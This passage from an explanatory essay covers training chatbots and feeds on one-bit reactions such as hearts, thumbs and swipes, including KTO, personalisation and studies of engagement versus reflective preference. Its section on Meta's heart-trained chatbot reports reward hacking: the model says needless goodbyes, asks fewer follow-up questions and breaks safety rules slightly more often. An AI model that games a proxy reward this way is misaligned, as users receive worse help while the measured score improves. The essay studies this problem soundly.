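Meta then used the reward model to train a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made similar replies more likely. A penalty limited how far the chatbot drifted from its original behaviour. Han and colleagues also used separate reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In the A/B test, each version answered about a million prompts.

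| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 19% to 37%, and for the 9.7% gain it is under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. After a correction, the 28% increase would very likely still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% gain might not be.

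Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. The gap of 0.25 at the higher weight implies that the experts whose judgements trained the helpfulness model would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% at the lower weight. Both versions trained on hearts also broke the safety rules slightly more often than the original chatbot on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

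The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone.

The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason. It overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and in one case it repeatedly said goodbye to a person typing gibberish. In another, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one.

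Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. In many cases of reward hacking, the training score rises while the outcome it predicts does not. Here, the score rose and people did give more hearts, but hearts were a poor measure of a good conversation. A reward model that predicted hearts more accurately might therefore have produced even more goodbyes.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring the lower one. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye could score well on the prompts used for hearts without being checked for helpfulness. They suggest that a future version could reward a predicted heart only if the reply also scores well for helpfulness. This rule would still allow a goodbye when the person is leaving.

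### Learning from stored answers without a reward model

Developers can also skip both the live experiment and the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to do this by 2024, trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Thumbs rarely come in such pairs, since Ruth normally sees one answer and rates it or moves on. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers marked good or bad.

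The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy, usually the model as it was at the start. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let

*r* = log (probability of *y* under the current model / probability of *y* under the frozen copy)

An *r* of 0 means that training hasn't changed the answer's probability, and a positive *r* means that the answer has become more likely. Each answer then gets a value:

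good answer: *v* = λ_D × σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))

bad answer: *v* = λ_U × σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

Here σ is the curve that turned *w* into a probability in the Cursor example. Training minimises the average of λ − *v*, where λ is λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. In effect, it raises *r* for good answers and lowers it for bad ones.

Suppose Ruth gives a draft birthday message a thumbs up. At the start of training, *r* and *z*₀ are both 0. With β at its usual 0.1 and λ_D at 1, the value *v* and the loss are both 0.5. The slope of the loss is −β × *v* × (1 − *v*), or −0.025. If training could adjust *r* directly, a step size of 8 would raise it to 0.2, making the draft e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely as before. A thumbs down would have made it 0.82 times as likely. A real update changes the model's weights, so it also affects the probability of similar drafts.

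The term *z*₀ measures how far the model has moved overall. To estimate it with little computation, Ethayarajh and colleagues match prompts with answers to other people's prompts and average the values of *r*, counting a negative average as 0. If training made the model more likely to write "Have a wonderful day!" whatever the question, mismatched answers of that kind would become more likely too, and *z*₀ would rise. If *z*₀ also reached 0.2, the value of Ruth's draft would drop back to 0.5. The model therefore improves only by making good answers more likely for the prompts they belong to. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed *z*₀, scores fell by 4.0 points on a test of school mathematics and 3.6 on a set of reasoning problems.

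The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an uneven mix of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is set between 10 and 15. By the same rule, each of Meta's hearts would need a weight of about 1,000 to 1,500. That would balance the totals, but answers without a heart would still count as bad.

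β controls how soon the model stops learning from an answer. In the example, the slope is steepest when *r* equals *z*₀. When they are 50 apart in either direction, it is about 38 times smaller. That sounds like a huge gap, but in a 500-word answer it takes a change of only about 10% in the probability of each word. So if someone approves an answer that training has made far less likely, KTO almost ignores the approval. This protects the model from accidental taps, but it can also make the model miss an unusual preference that is real.

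KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In their experiments with gambles, a typical person gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain. KTO keeps the reference point, but its default settings give good and bad answers equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge text differently from money, so the test results are a better reason to use KTO than the psychology.

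Across models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO when GPT-4 judged the answers. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on the mathematics test, against 40.0% with DPO, and still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. KTO also matched DPO on one model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. But these experiments mostly used datasets in which people or AI models had compared or scored answers, and the researchers converted the results into good and bad labels. The researchers didn't test KTO on thumbs from a working product, where people choose what to rate and often rate nothing.

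### What followed KTO

Researchers have since adapted KTO to other kinds of models and products. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to language models that repeatedly refine a whole passage, and *ToolRec* (2026) uses it to recommend queries in assistants that run on the user's device. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to code, where running a program can supply the label. Binary Classifier Optimization (2025), a closely related method, uses a different reference point, the midpoint between the average *r* of the good answers and the average *r* of the bad ones. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that this makes training more stable.

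Stored answers may also have come from an older model or another writer. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, compared training on stored answers with training on answers the model had just written. Fresh answers led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high in a test of following instructions. The researchers then adjusted the training on stored answers by regularly updating the frozen copy to match the current model and limiting the influence of words whose probability had changed a lot. With these changes, stored answers worked as well as fresh ones, and training ran up to six times faster. The method works only if the stored answers are good and the model was already fairly likely to write them. Last month's thumbs may meet that condition after a small update to an assistant, but probably not after a complete change of model.

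The three approaches therefore differ in how much fresh data they need. Cursor needs new human reactions for every round, so it can complete at most 16 rounds a day. Meta collected its hearts in advance and then ran about 10,000 training steps in one or two days on 256 specialised chips. At Cursor's pace, 10,000 rounds would take about two years, although each round can draw on millions of reactions. Meta's chatbot still wrote fresh replies during training, but the reward model scored them, so nobody had to read them. The reward model's predictions may become unreliable if the new replies differ too much from the ones users had reacted to.

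KTO is the simplest of the three to run because the model doesn't generate text during training. It suits a company that has a large store of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but can't release a new model every two hours. A product with few users could hardly copy Cursor's method.

### One model for everyone or one for each person

All the systems described so far train a model that everyone shares. If 60% of people like jokes in their answers and 40% don't, a shared model that can't tell them apart will tend to joke with everyone. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO, at its default settings, favours the majority in such conflicts, and note that this would be unfair under many theories of fairness. An assistant that adapts to Ruth could leave the jokes out, but she supplies far fewer reactions than the millions that Cursor and Meta collect.

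Researchers can reduce the number of reactions needed from each person by first learning from many people how tastes differ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, trained a set of shared scoring functions on many people's choices. The system then has to learn only one weight per function for each new user. Suppose one function measures brevity and another warmth, although functions found by training may not have such clear meanings. Ruth's weights are 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth. If answer A scores one point higher for brevity and answer B one point higher for warmth, A leads by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the model predicts that she will choose A with probability σ(1), or 73%.

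To find the weights, the system has the person choose between two answers at a time, using the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. After about ten choices, it adjusted GPT-4o's answers to each person's taste, and these beat the default answers 67% of the time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a similar method that needs a few dozen ranked pairs. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests adaptation to new users with up to 50 pairs per user on one of its datasets.

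Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, like a thumb, but it is much more useful for learning a person's preferences because the system chose the question, the person saw both answers, and every question got a reply. Ten thumbs from ordinary use would probably reveal much less, since Ruth might give all ten to answers that nearly everybody likes.

To personalise a model without asking any questions, Ma and colleagues treated a person's own writing as if it had a thumbs up and other people's writing as if it had a thumbs down. On a test of writing reviews in a person's style, ordinary KTO scored 0.298 for word overlap with the real reviews, lower than the 0.319 from simply training on the person's own texts. Other people's reviews are mostly well written too, so penalising them also penalised ordinary good writing. They then estimated how much the other texts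 had in common with the person's own and reduced the penalty accordingly, which raised the score to 0.353. The labels weren't real reactions, but treating every message without a heart as a bad one could cause the same problem.

### Learning when one person wants help

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) report the best recent test with real one-bit reactions. They built Coco, an assistant that watches a person's screen and decides when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week during their normal work. A thumbs up counted as a success, while a thumbs down, or dismissing a suggestion without opening it, counted as an unwanted interruption. Asking for help while Coco was silent counted as a missed opportunity.

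The researchers combined the counts into a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × successes / (2 × successes + interruptions + missed opportunities)

Three successes, four interruptions and two missed opportunities give a score of 6/12, or 0.5. Over the week, the average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people had a score of zero on the first day because Coco had made no helpful suggestions, and all six later received some they rated as helpful.

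In this study, Coco rewrote its own instructions in response to each person's reactions, without changing the weights of its underlying model. Separately, one of the researchers used it for a week and examined what it had learned. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" note as a sign that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but stayed silent when they were scrolling through to check the document.

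An assistant that learns only from reactions to its suggestions could stop making them. If Ruth dismisses Coco's first few suggestions, Coco makes fewer, so she has fewer chances to correct it. Shao and colleagues therefore had the model search its records for moments when the person repeated an operation, got stuck or asked an AI for help, and treat its silence at those moments as a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that these are guesses about what the person wanted, but the guesses lead to new suggestions that the person can accept or reject. Cursor's simplified reward carries a similar risk, since silence always earns 0.

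Coco's score rose a lot, but the study had no comparison group using a version that didn't adapt. The score would also improve if people gave up asking for help, because Coco would then record fewer missed opportunities. In a separate test on simulated users, adaptation raised F1 from 0.14 to 0.81 for one persona, but only from 0.18 to 0.21 for a more reserved one. Across all the simulated users, the same model's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%. Shao and colleagues call this increase slight, but it could matter to someone who dislikes interruptions.

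*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) compares three assistants. One used average preferences from a whole population, another updated after each round of feedback, and a third switched between adaptive and fixed responses. People with the fully adaptive assistant often said that it used their earlier feedback or became less disruptive. This shows that people can notice adaptation, but noticing it doesn't mean they got better help.

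A personal model also has to adapt when the person's preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) compares agents that ask questions before acting with agents that receive corrections afterwards. Asking first prevented many early mistakes. But when users' preferences changed, agents that relied only on asking first rarely asked again, because they wrongly treated the earlier answers as current. Corrections after the action let the agents recover. An assistant for Ruth would therefore benefit from a few questions at the start and an easy way to correct it later.

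Most requests get no reaction from the user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes a reward model that scores several possible answers using a description of the person, based on their past conversations. If Ruth usually prefers answers with figures and evidence, such answers score higher even when she gives no reaction. An error in the description could affect many answers before she notices it.

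Personal agents that act on someone's behalf also collect approvals and refusals, another kind of one-bit reaction. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, describes Dots as always-on agents and lists reviewing and approving actions among the user's controls. Approving an action mainly gives permission, whereas a thumbs up gives an opinion. For example, a user may refuse to let an agent send a good email because she has decided to phone instead.

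If a developer did use approvals as rewards, they could use Cursor's formula to set a much stricter threshold. With a reward of 0.05 for an approval and −0.95 for a refusal, an action would be worth proposing only when the chance of approval was above 95%. Even then, Ruth would approve each action before it was taken, so the developer would also need to record whether she was happy with the result.

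## Does a swipe show a preference or an impulse?

A swipe can show either a preference or an impulse, and the recorded data is often the same. If Ruth swipes right on gossip videos every night, a feed trained on her swipes will show her more of them, whether she enjoys them or wishes she could stop watching.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform interpreting its users' behaviour to a party host who finds that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. A kind host who refills it could make things worse. In their mathematical model, the platform also wants to make people happy, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from pursuing advertising revenue.

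### Two selves watching one feed

The model splits each person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts first. If a video hooks it, the person goes straight on to the next video without deciding anything. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
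- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

While Ruth's reflective self is interested, she watches one video, then a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of videos is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Each video gives her *v* and takes away *W*, so this part of the session is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*).

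Once she has had enough, she can leave only when a video fails to hook her. She watches one unwanted video with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which comes to *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. These videos give her reflective self nothing, and each still costs *W*. Adding the two parts gives

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

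The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it refuses if the expected utility is negative. To do this, it only needs to know roughly how worthwhile visits tend to be, not *p* or *q*.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so Ruth wants five videos on average. The feed then finds increasingly compulsive videos. The table's third column shows her utility if those videos are no more valuable to her than the old ones, and the last column shows it if they are more valuable.

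| Chance of being hooked (*p*) | Videos per session | Utility if *v* stays at 2 | Utility if *v* rises to 2 + *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 |

If *v* stays at 2, then at *p* = 5/6 Ruth watches five videos she wants and five she doesn't, and the wasted time cancels out the benefit. If *p* rises any further, she stops opening the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Her sessions fall from ten videos to none, although an engineer tracking session length would have seen steady improvement until then.

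People with better things to do quit the platform sooner. If a friend of Ruth's has the same tastes but a *W* of 1.2, the friend's utility is 2.8 at *p* = 0.5 and −0.8 at *p* = 0.8. The friend has therefore quit by the time Ruth is watching nine videos a session. A platform that averages session length only over people who visited would miss this, because the friend no longer visits.

### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

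Now suppose the videos in the feed get better instead. None are compulsive, so *p* stays at 0, while *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and *v* from 2 to 2.1. Sessions again double from five videos to ten, but Ruth's utility rises from 5 to 11. In this case, a platform that maximised session length would also maximise her utility. An A/B test that measured only session length would score this change the same as the one that left her with zero utility.

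Compulsive videos aren't always bad for her either. Funny videos may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching, as in the last column of the table. In that case, utility peaks at about 6.5, when *p* is about 0.55. After that, utility falls as sessions keep getting longer, and it reaches zero only when sessions average 14.5 videos.

Sessions can also lengthen for a bad reason unrelated to impulse. Suppose a series of repair tutorials spreads five videos' worth of instruction over ten. With *p* at 0, *q* at 0.9 and *v* at 1.4, Ruth watches ten videos and her utility falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the content with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than other content on offer only if it is more compulsive, or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

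Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some ways for a platform to find out whether people keep watching because they are interested or because they are hooked. It could suggest a break, since a person who is still interested will carry on and one who is hooked will often leave. It could also switch on autoplay and see which topics gain most. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more compulsive. Both tests work only if the designer is right about how breaks and autoplay affect people. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't try them on a real platform, so their model shows that session length can mislead, but not how often it does.

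### What carries over to a single reaction

A single click can also reflect either a preference or an impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a page of thumbnails, where the user scans the options and immediately picks any that tempts her. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. A click on a crowded page is therefore weaker evidence of what the user would choose on reflection.

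The model's formulas for session length don't apply to likes. A like takes almost no time, so there is no *W* to subtract and no point at which too many likes make the user quit. The model also has no like button, so anyone applying it to likes would have to decide which of the user's selves presses the button.

Skips fit even less well. In the model, impulse only keeps people watching, but it might also make Ruth skip a documentary after half a second, even though she would have been glad she watched it. On a full-screen feed, swiping a video away also brings up the next one, so fifty quick skips in a row could mean that she dislikes all fifty videos, that she can't put the app down, or both.

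Likes and skips have one advantage over session length because each applies to a particular video. A platform can see that Ruth finishes gossip clips and skips documentaries, but it can't tell which of those habits she would endorse.

### A model of temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model individual choices. Each item has an *enrichment* value, which is what the person wants to get from it, and a *temptation* value, which is its immediate pull. Both can differ from person to person. People choose the option with the highest score:

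choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

When they rate something afterwards, they use the same formula with a larger λ. Anwar and colleagues assume this because rating usually involves more thought than choosing. In their simulations, λ was typically about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. With those weights and some invented values, Ruth's options for an evening might look like this:

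| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Celebrity gossip | 2 | 7 | 5.75 | 3.25 |
| Betting app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | – |

The betting app is on her phone whatever the streaming service does. A service that learned from clicks would recommend gossip, and she would get an enrichment of 2. One that learned from ratings would recommend the documentary, but she would open the betting app instead and get 0. The science show is the best choice, because it is tempting enough for her to choose it over the betting app and gives her 5. Recommending gossip alongside it would reduce her enrichment to 2, because she would pick the gossip.

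The answer changes if her alternative is preparing a talk for work, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2. Her choice score for that is 3.75, which is higher than the documentary's but lower than the science show's. The service should then offer the documentary, because she would turn it down and prepare her talk. Anwar and colleagues prove that if the platform knows all these values and how likely each alternative is, its best policy is to recommend, in every round, the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, counting what the person would do if she turned it down.

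One of the researchers had experienced the problem. The first DVD they ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and they returned it unwatched four months later. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when they had little else to do.

The evidence for the method is weaker than the proof. Anwar and colleagues used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, which doesn't record what people were offered or what they turned down. They simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings, assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment, and estimated how tempting each film was. They treated these estimates as the truth and compared recommenders in the simulation. Their method beat recommenders based on ratings or clicks, but it was designed for the kind of simulated person they tested it on, so the result doesn't show that real viewers are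 torn between enrichment and temptation.

### Clicks that hide how much people care

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find a similar gap between engagement and utility in a model where people have no inner conflict and always choose what is best for them. The gap arises because a click on something mildly pleasant looks the same as a click on something wonderful.

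The platform shows two items at a time, and each is either popular or niche. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a lot to a few people and −1 to the rest, and their average value is 0, the same as choosing neither item. For example, if one person in 100 loves niche items, they are worth 99 to that person. Every value also varies randomly, so people don't always choose the same type.

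If the platform shows two popular items, people choose one of them 84% of the time. Fans of niche items would click nearly every time if offered one, but they are only one person in 100, and their click rate would rise by at most 16 percentage points. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most clicks by never showing niche items.

The proposed alternative starts by showing one item of each type. About 91% of people who aren't fans turn down the niche item the first time, and the system then shows them only popular items. Fans keep choosing niche items and keep getting them. For a platform that values a click in the next round 99% as much as one now, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53%. If the platform counted only clicks in the current round, it would lose 10.6% of its engagement and still raise utility by 29%.

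The size of the gain comes largely from how the researchers defined niche tastes. If one user in 100 is a fan who gains 99, the average rises by about 1 per round, compared with an average of 1.86 with only popular items. In the model, rarer fans are correspondingly keener, so the gain never shrinks. Further simulations used a wider range of tastes, and the platform didn't know how those tastes were distributed. In these, a simpler trial period also raised utility a lot with little downside when fans were rare. Besbes and colleagues didn't test either method on real users.

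These two models lead to opposite advice about variety. According to Besbes and colleagues, adding a different option does little harm and can reveal what someone loves, but for Anwar and colleagues, the same option could tempt them away from something better. A designer would need to know why people click before choosing between the models, and a click log doesn't record that.

### Training on rushed choices

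If quick reactions come more from impulse, an algorithm trained on them should learn more of that impulse. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity*. They studied people's tendency to favour their own group, which they expected to be stronger in snap decisions than in slow ones.

Researchers asked 981 people in the United States to choose four films from a list of 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, such as "Amanda A." The researchers randomly assigned these names, which suggested different races and genders. Some participants had 5 minutes, were told this wasn't long, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

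People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, while people in a rush were 3.1 points more likely. On average, people chose about 18% of the films that the other group recommended. The 1.7-point gap between the two effects could easily be due to chance, because each effect probably has a standard error of around 0.8 points, judging by the reported significance levels.

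A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear bias in either condition. The estimates were 0.8 points when the men were not rushed and 0.5 when they were, the reverse of the order in the first experiment.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same people.

| | Own-group bias in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking |
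|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unrushed | 1.4 points | about 1 place |
| First experiment, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment, unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Second experiment, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured the person's own group more. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm can magnify a small bias. People choose films for many reasons, so a small bias is hard to see in individual choices. The algorithm averages out the other reasons, then ranks a film with an 18.1% predicted chance of being chosen above every film at 18.0%.

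However, the same process can magnify a bias that arose by chance. In the second experiment, the rushed men showed slightly less bias than the unrushed men, yet the algorithm trained on the rushed men's choices showed more. It is hard to explain that result by saying the algorithm inherited a stronger bias from hasty people. The first experiment fits the theory well, but the two together support it only weakly.

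A larger study would help. In a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two experiments with 1,600 white men each. One compares unrushed choices with choices made in a 5-minute rush, and the other compares them with choices made in a 1-minute rush. The main outcome is the difference between the rushed and unrushed groups. However, each experiment can reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.1 points, and the first film experiment found a difference of 1.7.

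Agan and colleagues also looked for the pattern on Facebook. They compared the News Feed, which learns from quick reactions to friends' posts, with People You May Know, which learns from decisions about whom to add as a friend. In a survey of 300 users, people said they gave more thought to adding friends. The researchers recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users and asked the users how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions for 436 of these users. Results were similar for Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India, though the estimate for friend suggestions was much less precise.

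For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 45% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten in their feeds and 60% of the ten they had reacted to. These figures are consistent with reactions being more biased than considered wishes and the feed learning from reactions. But people may also react more to close friends, out of loyalty or habit, and close friends are often of the same race. The bias in the feed remained when the researchers excluded family members, but users are also close to people outside their family. The two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought people give to their reactions, so the film experiments are a more direct test.

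### Which self should count?

In the two-selves model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that utility includes only the reflective self's utility, not the impulsive self's enjoyment. This assumption makes a large difference. At *p* = 5/6, Ruth watched five unwanted videos and had a utility of 0. If each of those videos also gave her momentary amusement worth 1, and that amusement counted, her utility would be 5.

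One objection to overruling a user's clicks is that somebody else has to decide what she really wants. Liscow and Markovits raise this problem for public policy in *Democratizing Behavioral Economics*. Economic experts differ from the population in both background and political views, which matters more when they correct people's choices than when they help people carry them out. Engineers who classify gossip as temptation and science as enrichment may likewise be describing their own tastes.

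A deeper objection is that neither self is the true one. Ruth may say she prefers documentaries because it sounds respectable, and gossip may be what she needs after a day of programming. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes state a preference to satisfy whoever is asking, and that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain. They call slow decisions "preferences" for convenience.

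A fast judgement can also be sophisticated. In *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) argue that calculations working through the likely consequences shape automatic judgements as well as deliberate ones. Ruth's quick skip may therefore draw on a good deal of what she knows about a video and where it is heading. By contrast, psychologists have often linked such calculations to deliberate judgements, and automatic judgements to habits that need less computation and are more error-prone.

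Anwar and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism that every recommender has to serve one self or the other. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ranking by clicks is neutral, because such ranking favours whichever self does the clicking. They also suggest letting people choose between an engagement-based recommender and one that accounts for temptation, and predict that people would always choose the latter, since the reflective self makes that choice. But this prediction follows from how they set up the two selves, and someone asked at midnight, halfway through a gossip video, might choose differently.

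Sunstein (2020) takes a middle position in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. He argues that regulators should start by respecting choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, provided the choices are well informed and reasonably free of bias, but should be open to evidence against that presumption. A feed that followed this rule would keep showing Ruth gossip until there was some sign that she regretted it. But someone would still have to judge whether a half-second swipe was free enough of bias to count, which brings back the original question.

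In *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue that leaving people alone does little about mistakes, while nudging everyone in the same direction ignores the differences between them. They want algorithms to act as thought partners instead, helping each person get closer to what she would choose after careful thought with all the available information. This answers the complaint about unrepresentative experts better than a fixed list of enriching topics would. But nobody can observe what Ruth would choose under those conditions, and an assistant that helps her think could also influence what she concludes.

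A platform can avoid much of this dispute when users have already said what they want. If Ruth asks to see fewer betting videos and then watches three in a row, a feed that follows her request is using her judgement rather than an engineer's. The same is true if she switches on break reminders. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people switch them on voluntarily. If the number rises as a platform gets better at holding attention, its longer sessions are probably making its users worse off. If Ruth has never made such a request, the case for overriding her clicks is much weaker, because the platform is only guessing that she would approve.

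## Do people endorse what their reactions select?

People say they want much of what engagement-based feeds show them, but they are less happy with the political posts and the time they spend scrolling. Researchers have tested this by asking people about individual posts, letting them build feeds or limit their screen time, and changing the ranking of real feeds.

### The Twitter audit

The most detailed comparison is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets mixed together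 in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's ranking at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. People choose whom to follow, so comparing ranked with chronological tweets shows what the ranking adds to that choice. The table gives the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

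| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Among the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% were hostile to the author's political opponents, compared with 38%. The ranked tweets also made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side. Milli and colleagues got similar results for anger and hostility when they had GPT-4, rather than readers, label the tweets.

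Anger alone doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, because someone may want to hear about an injustice that makes her furious. Asking people directly whether they wanted the tweets gives better evidence. Overall, they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological set. This suggests that the ranking did reasonably well with non-political tweets, such as those about sport or jokes. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so engineers who looked only at time would have missed people's dissatisfaction with the political tweets it chose.

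The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national election survey. The audit may also understate the ranking's effect. People often follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them, so some of that effect was already present in the chronological set.

### Ranking the same tweets by what people said

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person said no, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Suppose Ruth says yes to seven of her twenty tweets, says no to seven and is indifferent to six. Her new feed contains the seven she said yes to and three, drawn at random, of the six she was indifferent to.

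This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

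In Twitter's ranked feed, 16% of political tweets came from the reader's political opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Ranking by stated preferences instead made the feed calmer, partly by making it more one-sided.

Slow judgements may not always be fairer than fast ones. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that people's reactions favoured their own race more than their considered wishes did. Milli and colleagues found that people's considered wishes favoured their own political side more than their reactions did, and they suggest that people may favour their own side deliberately as well as by impulse. A platform that asked people what they wanted could therefore reduce racial bias but strengthen political bias.

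Milli and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing tweets without hostility, rather than random ones, when several had the same score. For Ruth, this affects only which three of the tweets she is indifferent to fill the last places, so her total score stays at seven. The adjusted feed had far less hostility than Twitter's and didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side.

The re-ranking is a best case for stated preferences, because people had already judged every tweet in it. A working platform would have to predict their answers to tweets they hadn't seen, but it could choose from far more than twenty tweets, including civil ones from the other side that people might have welcomed. The answers were also hardly deep reflection. A choice between yes, no and indifferent carries at most 1.58 bits, not much more than the one bit in a thumbs up or down. The main difference from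 a like is that everyone answered the same question about every tweet.

### Young adults as curators

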